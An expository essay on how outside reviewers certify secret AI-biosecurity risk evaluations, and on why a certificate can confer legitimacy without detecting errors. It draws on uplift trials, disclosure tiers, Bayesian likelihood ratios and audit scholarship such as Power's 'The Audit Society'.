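# Legitimacy and error detection in the review of secret AI-biosecurity evaluations

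## Confidential evaluations of AI and biological weapons, and who reviews them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now outscore human specialists on several tests of biological knowledge. This is useful in medicine and research, but it also raises the worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Many leading AI developers have committed to testing whether their models could do this. An evaluation is such a test, together with the analysis used to draw a conclusion about risk from the results. Developers run many evaluations, and others are run by government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

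Much of the evidence stays secret, mostly because of information hazards, the risks of spreading true information. A paper that showed exactly where a model helped a potential attacker would also help other attackers. The public therefore has to rely on people who are allowed to see the evidence. A cleared reviewer is an outsider who sees restricted evidence under either a government security clearance or a nondisclosure agreement with the company. A certificate is that reviewer's public statement that the assessment is sound, whether in a signed opinion or just a quoted endorsement. Its value depends a good deal on whether the reviewer could have found mistakes in the analysis, which readers can judge only if they know what the analysis consists of.

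### How the tests work

The cheapest kind of evaluation is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with automatic marking. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. One prominent benchmark, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), asks how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Expert virologists average 22.1% on it, and recent models score more than twice that. A low benchmark score is reassuring, but Ho and Berg argue that a high score is much harder to interpret because the questions leave out most of what makes real laboratory work difficult.

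In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and grade the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, sets out a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could provide). Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third expert gave it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2.

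Controlled uplift trials are designed like drug trials, with one group given the AI model and the other not. Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance from using the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) summarises a trial in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25%. People who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. That is an uplift of 2.53 times, under Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. If the 13 points are a margin of error, however, the uplift could be anywhere from 2.0 to about 3.0 times, a range that includes the threshold. Anthropic applied its stronger protections to the model anyway, on the grounds that it could not clearly rule out the danger.

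### What the results have to support

Anthropic reports its evaluations in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies each new model and describes its capabilities and safeguards. A risk report, published every three to six months, covers all the company's models, including those it uses only internally, and presents the company's argument about how large the catastrophic risks are, given its safeguards.

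Both documents reach conclusions about thresholds. Anthropic defines a model as having CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons, and a model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is currently the main barrier.

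The wording of a threshold is part of the analysis. Anthropic's earlier text referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company policies. The new text refers to replacing a world-leading specialist, which reads like a higher bar, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

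As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having the CB-1 capability, without claiming to have proved it. Its *Transparency Hub* records the same treatment for the later Claude Sonnet 5.5. A mistake in the CB-1 evaluations would change little because the matching protections are already in place. For CB-2, however, Anthropic has concluded that the capability is absent, and that conclusion has to be right. In June 2026 it called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to *Claude Fable 5*, an online copy of that month's system card.

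The evidence behind the September "no" is mixed. In one exercise, Anthropic and a partner firm paired five PhD-level biologists with experts in language models and gave the teams 16 hours to devise a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a generalist. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepts that generalists with the model largely closed the expertise gap in this scenario, though specialists kept a modest edge. But it gives more weight to red-teamers' reports of weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and errors that only an expert would catch. Anthropic may be right to do so, but this is a judgment that test scores cannot settle.

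### What stays secret, and why

The raw data of an evaluation are the questions, the model's answers, and the graders' marks. Analysts turn these into scores and comparisons, from which the developer draws a conclusion such as "below CB-2". A reviewer may then see some of this material and issue a certificate. The public receives the conclusion, perhaps the certificate, and any other material the developer chooses to publish.

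The Frontier Model Forum is an association of AI developers. Its brief *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information by who may see it.

- Raw data gets the tightest treatment. Private test sets and specific weaknesses of a model go only to those who need them, such as the developer, the evaluators and national security agencies. Some of the reasons are safety and some are commercial. There is also a technical reason for hiding test questions, because a published question can end up in the next model's training data and spoil the test.
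- Most of the analysis goes to "trusted networks" of governments, selected researchers and other developers. This covers detailed methods, full descriptions of the feared attack, and the interpretation of results.
- Conclusions are public at a high level, along with general methods, limitations and at least one example question, which the developer may redact.

The forum adds that several of these placements depend on the results. If a model has crossed a threshold, the developer may keep most of the potentially harmful detail private and publish only an overall risk level. This is sensible, but it means that a reader of a thin report cannot tell whether the findings were alarming or little work was done. Some experts the forum consulted wanted more openness for claims that a model lacks a capability, because such claims reveal less and outside scrutiny matters more. Anthropic's position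 on CB-2 is a claim of this kind.

A reviewer who certifies a secret evaluation usually cannot publish the evidence behind the verdict either. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a developer who must omit a sensitive detail show it to an independent third party and publish that party's statement. The public then learns that someone reviewed the detail but still cannot see it. Labeling redactions helps a little. Anthropic's February report labels its redactions, including a whole section and an appendix, so readers at least know where material is missing.

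### Five kinds of mistake

An analytic mistake is a fault in the way an evaluation gets from its test to its conclusion. It is a material error if it is large enough to change the conclusion or the confidence the conclusion deserves. It need not involve any dishonesty. Five kinds matter most here:

1. Weak elicitation, where the testers fail to draw out what the model can do. Someone gives a chess program one second per move and reports that it plays badly.
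2. Too small a sample. Three diners like a restaurant, and a critic announces that the whole town loves it.
3. A wrong comparison group. A typing school boasts that its graduates beat people who have never touched a keyboard.
4. A misreported result. A race official reads 25 minutes off the stopwatch and writes down 52.
5. An omitted risk pathway. A homeowner tests every lock on the front door and forgets that there is a back door.

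Most of these problems have been found, or at least suspected, in real evaluations. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 evidence posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, suggests that elicitation was weak in an automated biology task. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a budget of one million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). The assessment suggests that this budget was too small for a fair comparison, but says this could not be confirmed without more information. The chemistry ratings described above show the trouble with small samples, since one of the three experts disagreed completely with the other two.

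Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a number is wrong. Ho and Berg noticed that the original system card for Claude Opus 4 set a threshold for total uplift of five times the 25% baseline, or 125%. Because the card did not give the range of possible scores, readers could not tell whether the scale went above 100% or something was wrong.

The omitted pathway also has a recent example, though it concerns safeguards more than capabilities. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous exchanges. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document on ai.rud.is, the company had not noticed the gap earlier and retrospectively raised its rating of the risk from known weapons. The earlier analysis of capabilities could not have revealed the gap, however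 careful it was.

### One trial, several readings

A 2025 trial shows how much can depend on the analysis even when nobody makes a mistake. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with minimal lab experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to work with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Everyone attempted the same five tasks, from pipetting to growing cells, which together represented a longer virology workflow.

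The primary endpoint, the main outcome the researchers had named in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. By this measure, the models did not help.

But with only nine successes among 153 people, the trial provides very little evidence on whether AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of roughly 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So they ran an analysis they had not planned beforehand, which pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that the AI group's success on a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a moderate handicap and a substantial advantage for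 the AI group.

The results also depended on which participants were counted. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Excluding participants who missed too many sessions raised the rates to 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference became significant (P = 0.025).

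Hong and colleagues report all of this, so a reader can weigh it. The planned endpoint deserves to come first, and a post-hoc estimate deserves some suspicion, although the alternative models they tried gave broadly similar pooled results. Now suppose the same trial were secret and only one line of it reached the public. "No significant difference" would be true. It would also turn very easily into "no uplift", which the data do not support, and only someone with the full analysis could object. (The trial does not settle the question for current systems in any case. The newest models its participants used came out in August 2025, and the researchers themselves warn against treating the result as a worst case.)

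### What published reports leave out

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed after consulting 23 experts, is a checklist of what a developer should disclose about a chemical or biological benchmark, including how many questions it has, who graded the answers, how humans perform on it, and what result would change the conclusion. It covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a bad test perfectly.

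Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they tallied, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. No report printed an example question, gave full details of elicitation, or stated concretely what evidence would prove its conclusion false. Information hazards explain these omissions only in part. In March 2025, before any of the three reports appeared, the Frontier Model Forum put example questions in its tier of information for public release. It reserved elicitation methods for trusted networks, while noting that many experts disagreed.

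Two of their cases show how such omissions can mislead readers. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its report showed progress but not how the model compared with people. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model did better than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though they disclose that the humans had taken a harder version of the VCT. OpenAI's o3 report gave accurate figures but hid a real gain over the previous model, o1. OpenAI ran the VCT in an easier format with one correct answer per question, and both models scored 59%. In the harder format that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

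In June 2025, Ho and Berg looked more widely, at eight developers, and found no published information about biological evaluations from four of them: xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The others often left out marking rubrics, score ranges, elicitation methods and the identity of the red-teamers. Ho and Berg concluded that avoiding information hazards seemed "unlikely to be the full story" behind these omissions, and it is hard to see how the range of a score could help an attacker. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to take precautions over Claude Opus 4, because uncertainty was itself a reason for caution.

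Some of this has improved. In the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic prints its red-teaming rubric, plots each expert's rating separately and acknowledges that the automatic marking of one test may fail valid answers and pass invalid ones. *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but it was written with access only to the public evidence, and it notes that the human-run tests may have involved fewer than ten experts. Its main concern is that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of the non-public evidence on chemical and biological risk. Outside firms had helped build and run several of the tests, but producing data for a developer is different from checking the developer's conclusions. Such a check can find problems. When METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, saw non-public material on another part of the February risk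 report, its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

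## Legitimacy and error detection as two effects of a review

An outside review of a secret evaluation can make the public more willing to rely on the assessment, and it can find mistakes in it. These effects need not occur together, because they have different causes. The public reacts to what it can see, which is usually the reviewer's name and a sentence or two of endorsement. It does not see the work needed to find mistakes.

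### Trust and trustworthiness

Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that a developer made an assessment properly and that others may rely on it. The concept comes from the study of organisations, where Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, defined it as "a generalized perception or assumption" that what an organisation does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of its society. The perception does not have to be correct. Stephens (2025), in *Legitimacy in the Literature*, notes that some scholars use the word for organisations that actually meet people's expectations, but here it refers only to what people believe.

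People can come to believe in an assessment without reading any of it. Suchman's pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, so an investor who wants a model released will welcome almost any certificate. His moral legitimacy rests on approval, as when a citizen is glad that there was an independent review. Cognitive legitimacy rests on taking things for granted, as a busy official may do by assuming that a large company's safety documents are in order.

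Habit may be the most durable basis of legitimacy. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a chapter that Suchman co-wrote, gives the example of an old food company that shoppers accept without thinking and that government inspectors regularly examine and pass. The chapter treats the shoppers' acceptance as more secure, since an inspector might fail the company next time. A footnote adds that regulators may give some prominent organisations only pro forma scrutiny, so that official approval owes more to familiarity than to checking.

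The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), distinguishes trust, which other people give, from trustworthiness, which is the honesty, competence and reliability that would justify it. Polls measure trust. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists, but neither figure is evidence of whether a particular doctor or journalist deserves trust. Professional investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions while he was running a fraud, and parents refused the MMR vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was more dangerous than measles. Widespread trust can also be mistaken, and O'Neill rejects the advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong.

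She concludes that forms of audit which encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having. This is a strong position, since such an audit could still have some pleasant side effects, but it rightly requires anyone who praises a review for raising confidence to show that the confidence was deserved.

### Discovering a mistake and reporting it

Error detection is the finding and reporting of mistakes that are actually in the assessment. The standard account comes from accounting research. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and also report it. For a single material error in an evaluation, this gives:

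Chance of detection = chance of discovering the error × chance of reporting it once discovered

Detection in DeAngelo's sense depends on the chance that a reviewer finds an error multiplied by the chance that they report it, so it is very unlikely if either chance is very low. The probability is zero if a skilled reviewer has to keep quiet or if a reviewer willing to speak up never saw the data.

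DeAngelo's full definition, as quoted in Simunic and Stein's *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (1986), refers to the "market assessed" joint probability, meaning the probability as investors judge it. This makes sense in a theory of audit fees, because a client pays for what investors believe about its auditor. But investors can be wrong, so a definition based on their judgment mixes legitimacy with error detection. For a secret evaluation, the detection rate that matters is the share of material errors that the reviewer actually finds and reports. DeFond and Zhang's 2014 definition, which *Measuring Audit Quality* by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng sets beside DeAngelo's, is similarly ambiguous. It describes a better audit as one giving "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", which could mean that the accounts are better or that their readers feel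 surer of them.

The effects of a review also depend on who receives the report. Imagine 1,000 secret assessments, 200 of which contain a material error. A reviewer finds 140 of the errors and tells the developers privately, and the developers fix all 140. The share of flawed assessments falls from 20% to 6%. If nobody announces that a review took place, public trust doesn't change, so the review has detected errors without adding legitimacy. A public announcement could reduce trust, since "reviewer finds 140 serious errors" is an alarming headline, although the assessments are now much better than before.

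O'Neill uses medical consent as an example of a careful process that fails to win trust. Doctors must give patients long forms that most patients cannot follow. She thinks the doctors are very likely trustworthy, but that patients might trust them more after a simplified, honest explanation.

A review can confer legitimacy without detecting errors. Suppose a famous scientist spends an afternoon with a developer's staff, likes them, and agrees to a supportive quotation. Newspapers print it and worried officials relax, but the 200 flawed assessments are still flawed. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) describes organisations that keep outside support by leaving gaps between their formal structures and the work they actually do. The accounting scholar Michael Power later made a broader argument of this kind about auditing.

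### What a certificate is worth

How much a certificate should change a reader's mind depends on how often the reviewer certifies sound analyses and how often the same reviewer certifies flawed ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, combines these rates with the reader's starting estimate that the analysis is sound. The percentages below are invented for illustration, and measuring real detection rates is much harder.

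If a lenient reviewer examines the same 1,000 assessments before any corrections and certifies 95% of the sound ones and 90% of the flawed ones, 760 sound and 180 flawed assessments receive certificates. Of these 940 assessments, 19.1% contain a material error, compared with 20% of the original 1,000, so readers learn almost nothing from the certificate about whether an assessment is sound.

A strict reviewer certifies 90% of the sound assessments (720) and 30% of the flawed ones (60), so 60 of the 780 certified assessments, or 7.7%, are flawed. But this reviewer also wrongly refuses 80 sound assessments, compared with 40 for the lenient reviewer.

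A quicker calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a certificate if the analysis is sound divided by its probability if the analysis is flawed. The ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, for the lenient reviewer and 90/30, or 3, for the strict one. The initial odds that an assessment is sound are 4 to 1. A certificate from the strict reviewer multiplies them by 3, to 12 to 1, which means that one certified assessment in 13 is flawed, the same 7.7% as before. A certificate with a likelihood ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, even if it came from a distinguished reviewer.

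The lenient reviewer's high approval rate for sound work does not help much. A reviewer who signs everything certifies 100% of sound analyses, but the signature is no evidence that an analysis is sound. A certificate is valuable when a flawed analysis would probably not have received one.

DeAngelo's two steps, discovering an error and reporting it, show where a bad rate can come from. Suppose a reviewer discovers 60% of material errors and reports half of those. The reviewer then objects to only 30% of flawed assessments and certifies the other 70%, ignoring the occasional refusal for a mistaken reason. If the reviewer also certifies 90% of sound assessments, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3, and a certificate lowers the chance of error from 20% to only 16.3%. If the reviewer reported every error discovered, that chance would fall to 10%. If the reviewer instead discovered every error but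 still reported only half, it would fall to 12.2%. A developer that wanted a more informative certificate from this reviewer would do better to remove the obstacles to reporting than to perfect the reviewer's technical skill.

Simunic and Stein worked out a more optimistic version for financial audits. They assumed that an auditor keeps testing until any false alarm is resolved, and so never rejects sound accounts. If the starting chance of material error is 20% and the tests catch 90% of errors, a clean opinion lowers that chance to about 2%. In their second case, the starting chance is 50% and the reader expects the tests to catch 99% of errors, but they catch only 90%. The reader then believes the remaining risk is 1% when it is 9%, and cannot discover the difference from the opinion itself.

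### Hiring three reviewers and showing one

A developer can also weaken a certificate without influencing any reviewer, for example by hiring three strict reviewers who work independently and publishing one favourable review if it gets any.

If the analysis is sound, each reviewer has a 10% chance of refusing to certify it. The chance that all three refuse is 0.1%, so the developer gets at least one certificate 99.9% of the time. If the analysis is flawed, each reviewer has a 70% chance of refusing. The chance that all three refuse is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, so the developer gets at least one certificate 65.7% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5, and the chance that a certified analysis is flawed rises from 7.7% to 14.1%. With ten reviewers it would be 19.5%, and a certificate would be about as uninformative as one from the lenient reviewer.

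Every reviewer here is honest, and every word of the published review may be true. The reader's mistake is to treat the most favorable of three opinions as the only one. The 14.1% chance of error is also an average over very different cases, which the public cannot tell apart because the certificate is the same in each. The chance is below 1% if all three reviewers approved, but about 80% if one approved and two refused.

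These figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, but reviewers of a secret evaluation may have similar training and receive the same incomplete files. If all three always reached the same verdict, hiring extra reviewers would not give the developer more chances of approval, and the likelihood ratio would stay at 3. However, three published approvals would be no stronger evidence than one.

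The starting estimate matters as well, as the table shows.

| What the public sees | Likelihood ratio | Chance of error if it began at 5% | If it began at 20% | If it began at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate from the lenient reviewer | 1.06 | 4.7% | 19.1% | 48.6% |
| Certificate from a reviewer who discovers 60% of errors and reports half of those | 1.29 | 3.9% | 16.3% | 43.8% |
| One favourable review from three strict reviewers, the others hidden | 1.52 | 3.3% | 14.1% | 39.7% |
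| Certificate from the only strict reviewer hired | 3 | 1.7% | 7.7% | 25.0% |
| Three independent strict reviewers, all published and all favourable | 27 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 3.6% |

A reader with a low starting estimate of error can end up with a reassuring number after a nearly useless review. In the 5% column, the lenient reviewer's certificate lowers the chance of error only from 5% to 4.7%, so the reassurance comes almost entirely from the reader's starting estimate.

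One remedy is a duty to disclose every review, with a penalty for hiding one. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who privately holds an estimate of an asset's value and must pay damages if buyers later discover that he concealed it. Dye reports some surprising predictions about how the seller's choice changes with the size of the damages, so a penalty may not work in the obvious way. A penalty also works only if someone can discover what was hidden, which is difficult when nondisclosure agreements bind the reviewers.

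### Two eminent reviewers

Suppose two virologists, Adler and Brandt, are equally famous and honest. Adler reads a ten-page summary of a secret evaluation. Brandt spends a month with the raw data, recalculates the scores and questions the graders. Both then issue the same statement: "I have reviewed this assessment and find its conclusion well supported."

The public has the same reason to accept either statement, so the two statements confer the same legitimacy. But Brandt could have found mistakes that Adler, the other virologist, could not. If an analyst wrote down 52 where the data read 25, Brandt can compare the two numbers, while Adler sees only a plausible 52. Adler would probably also miss weak elicitation, because a summary rarely includes the prompts and failed attempts that would expose it. An expert could still notice from ten pages that the developer compared the model with the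 wrong group of people or forgot a whole route to harm, so the detection rate from a summary is above zero, though lower than Brandt's and probably much lower.

Suppose Adler performs like the lenient reviewer and Brandt like the strict one. A member of the public who knows that one of them signed, but not which, should put the chance of error at 14.0%. One more sentence about what the signatory had read would change that estimate to 19.1% or 7.7%.

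Conversely, if an unknown doctoral student replaced Brandt and did the same month of work equally well, the detection rate would stay the same, but the review would lose most of its legitimacy.

Fear of embarrassment over a later failure may not stop a famous virologist from signing after reading only a summary. Simunic and Stein note that investors cannot watch an audit and that an auditor's own claim to have followed proper standards is in itself meaningless, so investors rely on the firm's name instead. This is reasonable if bad work eventually damages the name, but Simunic and Stein thought the feedback was poor even in finance. Because courts hold each auditor to the level of care it promised, they expected thorough and superficial firms to lose lawsuits at about the same rate, so investors would learn much only from an unusual run of losses. Feedback is weaker still for a secret evaluation,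 because a dangerous capability that the analysts missed may never lead to an attack, and outsiders without the data cannot go back and find the error. Adler could therefore sign many evaluations after reading only summaries and still keep a good reputation.

A longer certificate does not necessarily tell readers more either. Francis (2022), in *Going Big, Going Small, Strategies for Researching Audit Quality*, writes that audit reports are usually criticized as pass-or-fail verdicts in standard language that convey very little. Regulators responded by requiring auditors to discuss the most difficult parts of each audit. According to Francis, research so far has found little evidence that these expanded reports give investors new information.

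### Legitimacy as a good in itself

Legitimacy has value beyond public relations, because modern economies depend on people acting on documents they cannot check. Francis calls the audit a trust-building mechanism and argues that without it investors and lenders would be less willing to part with their money, which would hurt economic growth. Simunic and Stein point out that most audits find no material error, and that this result is still valuable to honest managers, who otherwise have no good way to distinguish themselves from dishonest ones. A developer with a sound evaluation is in the same position. If nobody believes the evaluation, medical researchers may have to wait for a useful model, and governments may decline to pay for further testing.

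Organisations benefit from acceptance. Deephouse and colleagues cite studies in which endorsements and ties to other institutions improved the survival of non-profits in Toronto, and in which legitimacy made American hospitals less likely to close. They also argue that legitimate organisations find partners more easily and face fewer challenges to what they do. But these benefits go to the endorsed organisation, and a hospital that survives because people approve of it is not necessarily a better hospital. The findings explain why a developer would want a certificate, whether or not its analysis is correct.

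The argument from fairness is better. People who may bear a risk have a reasonable claim that the company creating it should not be the only judge of its size. An outside review can honour that claim even when the reviewer misses something, just as a fair trial can end in the wrong verdict. But fairness requires an honest attempt to assess the risk. A trial is not fair if the judge has read only the prosecutor's summary, even if the verdict is correct. This defence therefore covers Brandt, even if Brandt's review fails, but it covers Adler only if Adler tells the public how little there was to read.

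A review might also help by getting people to act on sound findings. Suppose a finding that a model is safe would allow some beneficial use. Acting on it makes sense if the ratio of the loss from a flawed finding to the gain from a sound one is lower than the odds that the finding is sound. Those odds are 4 to 1 before any review, about 4.2 to 1 after the lenient reviewer certifies the finding, and 12 to 1 after the strict reviewer does. The lenient certificate should therefore change a decision only when the possible loss is between 4 and 4.2 times the possible gain, which is very rare. The strict certificate could justifiably change many more decisions. For a catastrophic biological risk, however, the loss may be thousands of times the gain, and then even one strict certificate is far from enough.

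However, real people do not start with the correct odds, and this is the best argument for legitimacy. If the public believes that 60% of evaluations are flawed when the true figure is 20%, a certificate that only reassures people will move opinion towards the truth. Parents who feared the MMR vaccine would have welcomed something like this. But the certificate improves opinion only by luck, because it would reassure people just as much if the true figure were 90%. Examining the analyses is the only way to know whether the public is too worried or not worried enough.

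Simunic and Stein identify another benefit, that managers behave better when they know an audit is coming. A developer's analysts might also take more care if they expected an outsider to go through their work. The reviewer doesn't have to find any errors for this to happen, but the analysts must believe that the reviewer would find them. They are much harder to convince of this than the public, because they know whether the reviewer asked for the raw data.

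Organisations that try too hard for approval also risk "protesting too much" and looking manipulative, as Ashforth and Gibbs (1990) warn in *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation*. O'Neill observes that two or three decades of stricter accountability, in Britain and elsewhere, coincided with falling public trust in the people held to account. The coincidence does not establish a cause, and she is astonished at how little anyone had investigated why trust fell, but she suspects that many of the systems gave ordinary people no evidence they could use. She dismisses running a serious check in private and a reassuring campaign in public as "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters", and wants the check itself to give non-experts evidence they can understand.

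## The argument that auditing reassures more than it checks

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, made the best-known argument that a check can satisfy the public without checking much. By the 1990s British organisations faced financial, medical, environmental and many other audits. In *The Audit Society*, first published in 1997, Power (1999) argued that people expected more from these audits than auditors could deliver, and that audits often harmed the audited organisations. If he is right, a review can keep a good reputation for years while finding few mistakes, even if nobody lies. Critics have seriously weakened his argument, but mostly in parts that matter little for a secret evaluation.

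### Five premises and a conclusion

Power began the argument in a 1994 essay, also called "The Audit Society", and returned to it after the book in *Auditing and the production of legitimacy* (2003). Much of the essay's wording appears in a hostile reading of it, Maltby's *There is no such thing as an audit society* (2007). As a list of premises, the argument looks like this:

1. People demand more accountability than anyone can supply by looking. An investor cannot watch a company's managers all day, and a minister cannot watch every hospital, so both ask a third party to check.
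2. The third party cannot watch everything either. Auditors therefore examine the organisation's own system of control and leave most of the activity alone. In a hospital, they might ask whether the infection committee meets and keeps minutes, which is much quicker than looking for infections.
3. Organisations reshape themselves to be auditable. A teacher who used to adjust a lesson as it went along now writes a plan and sticks to it, because an inspector can read a plan.
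4. Outsiders cannot easily see how good an audit was. A clean report after careful work looks just like a clean report after careless work. Power put this more strongly in 1994, writing that "audit success or failure is never a public fact".
5. Failures therefore lead to more auditing. When a company collapses soon after a clean report, people blame that auditor and ask for a stricter audit. Few of them conclude that auditing does not work.

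Power's conclusion was that "submission to audit establishes legitimacy regardless of the operational substance of audit".

The argument depends mainly on two premises, that auditors can examine only a little and that outsiders cannot tell how much they examined. If both are true, a thorough audit and a superficial one will earn about the same trust. The other premises explain why the situation lasts. An organisation that has arranged itself around its auditors gives them less and less to find, and a public that answers each failure with another audit never asks what audits achieve. Even so, "regardless" is too strong a word for what the premises support, because an audit's quality may be invisible when the report comes out but obvious three years later.

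The expectations gap is the accountants' term for the difference between what auditors do and what the public thinks they do. Many people expect an audit to catch fraud or warn of a collapse, and it often does neither. Textbooks treat the gap as a problem for the profession, but Power thought it suited both auditors and regulators. Auditors could charge fees that matched the high expectations, and regulators could point to a high level of assurance. They didn't need to conspire, because neither had a reason to correct the public's mistake.

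Power concluded that more auditing was unlikely to bring more transparency or more democracy, according to *In checking, we trust*, Bogdanor's review of his book. Bogdanor found this conclusion hard to dispute, and his main complaint was that the book was too short.

### What "ritual of verification" means

The book's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, describes audits as rituals, meaning acts that people perform in a set form and that affect onlookers because of that form. An audit opinion with the standard wording and the right signature reassures investors in a way that the same findings in an informal note would not, even if they were correct.

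An audit can be a ritual even when the auditors are sincere and their tests are useful. A surgeon's hand-washing before an operation is a ritual that also removes bacteria. The worry is that onlookers can see the washing but not the bacteria, so they would be just as calm if the soap did nothing. Calling the procedure a ritual does not settle whether the soap works. Power's essay sometimes reads as though it did, for instance where he describes audit as a process that "ritually purified" new dangers so that managers could carry on as before.

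Much of this argument goes back to Meyer and Rowan's 1977 article on formal structure as ceremony. They called the gap between an organisation's official structure and its daily work "decoupling". They wrote that hospitals treat patients but try to ignore their own cure rates, and that schools produce students but play down measures of what the students have learned. A "logic of confidence" keeps such organisations running, in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job properly. People maintain this assumption by not looking, by being tactful about what they see, and by overlooking whatever does not fit. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees also tend to accept credentials at face value.

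Meyer and Rowan did not think this was fraud. They thought good faith might be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts when the official rules made little sense. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations do more good than harm.

Meyer and Rowan differ from Power on how inspection affects legitimacy. They argue that serious inspection threatens it, because sending in an inspector suggests that somebody may be incompetent or dishonest, whereas Power argues that organisations gain legitimacy by submitting to audit. The two accounts are compatible if organisations welcome the audits that are unlikely to disrupt anything, and Meyer and Rowan do say that organisations "minimize and ceremonialize inspection and evaluation". A developer that wants public approval could therefore refuse a review or invite a gentle one. Inviting a review looks much better than refusing one,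 but the review is informative only if the reviewer could have embarrassed the developer.

Their examples also help explain the appeal of the eminent reviewer who reads a ten-page summary. They list the Nobel Prize and "endorsements by important people" among the ceremonial measures of an organisation's worth. A university that hires a laureate may attract grants and brighter students, even though it gets less teaching for its money. They add that economic analyses nobody reads or believes can still help managers after a plan fails, because the managers can show they followed prudent procedures. A certificate could protect a developer in the same way after an accident, however little the signatory had read.

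Brian Pentland, in *Getting comfortable with the numbers* (1993), studied how this confidence begins inside an audit team. His auditors talk about whether they are "comfortable" with a figure. A junior works on an account until it seems right and initials the page, a senior relies on the initials, and a partner signs an opinion that passes the comfort on to investors. The feeling can be useful, since an experienced auditor's unease may be the first sign of a fraud. But tidy files and pleasant company can also make people comfortable, and Pentland's observations do not measure how often the feeling was right. The source of the comfort matters in a secret evaluation, because a signatory who relies on the developer's summary is passing on the confidence of the developer's own staff.

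### Where the critics do damage

Humphrey and Owen (2000), in *Debating the 'Power' of Audit*, questioned Power's explanation for the growth of auditing, his definition of audit, his idea of auditability, and the link he drew between audit and performance measurement. They also thought auditing could play a more positive role than he allowed. The link with performance measurement matters for the premise that organisations reshape themselves. If a hospital neglects its sickest patients to meet a waiting-time target, the target may be to blame, and the hospital might do the same without an auditor.

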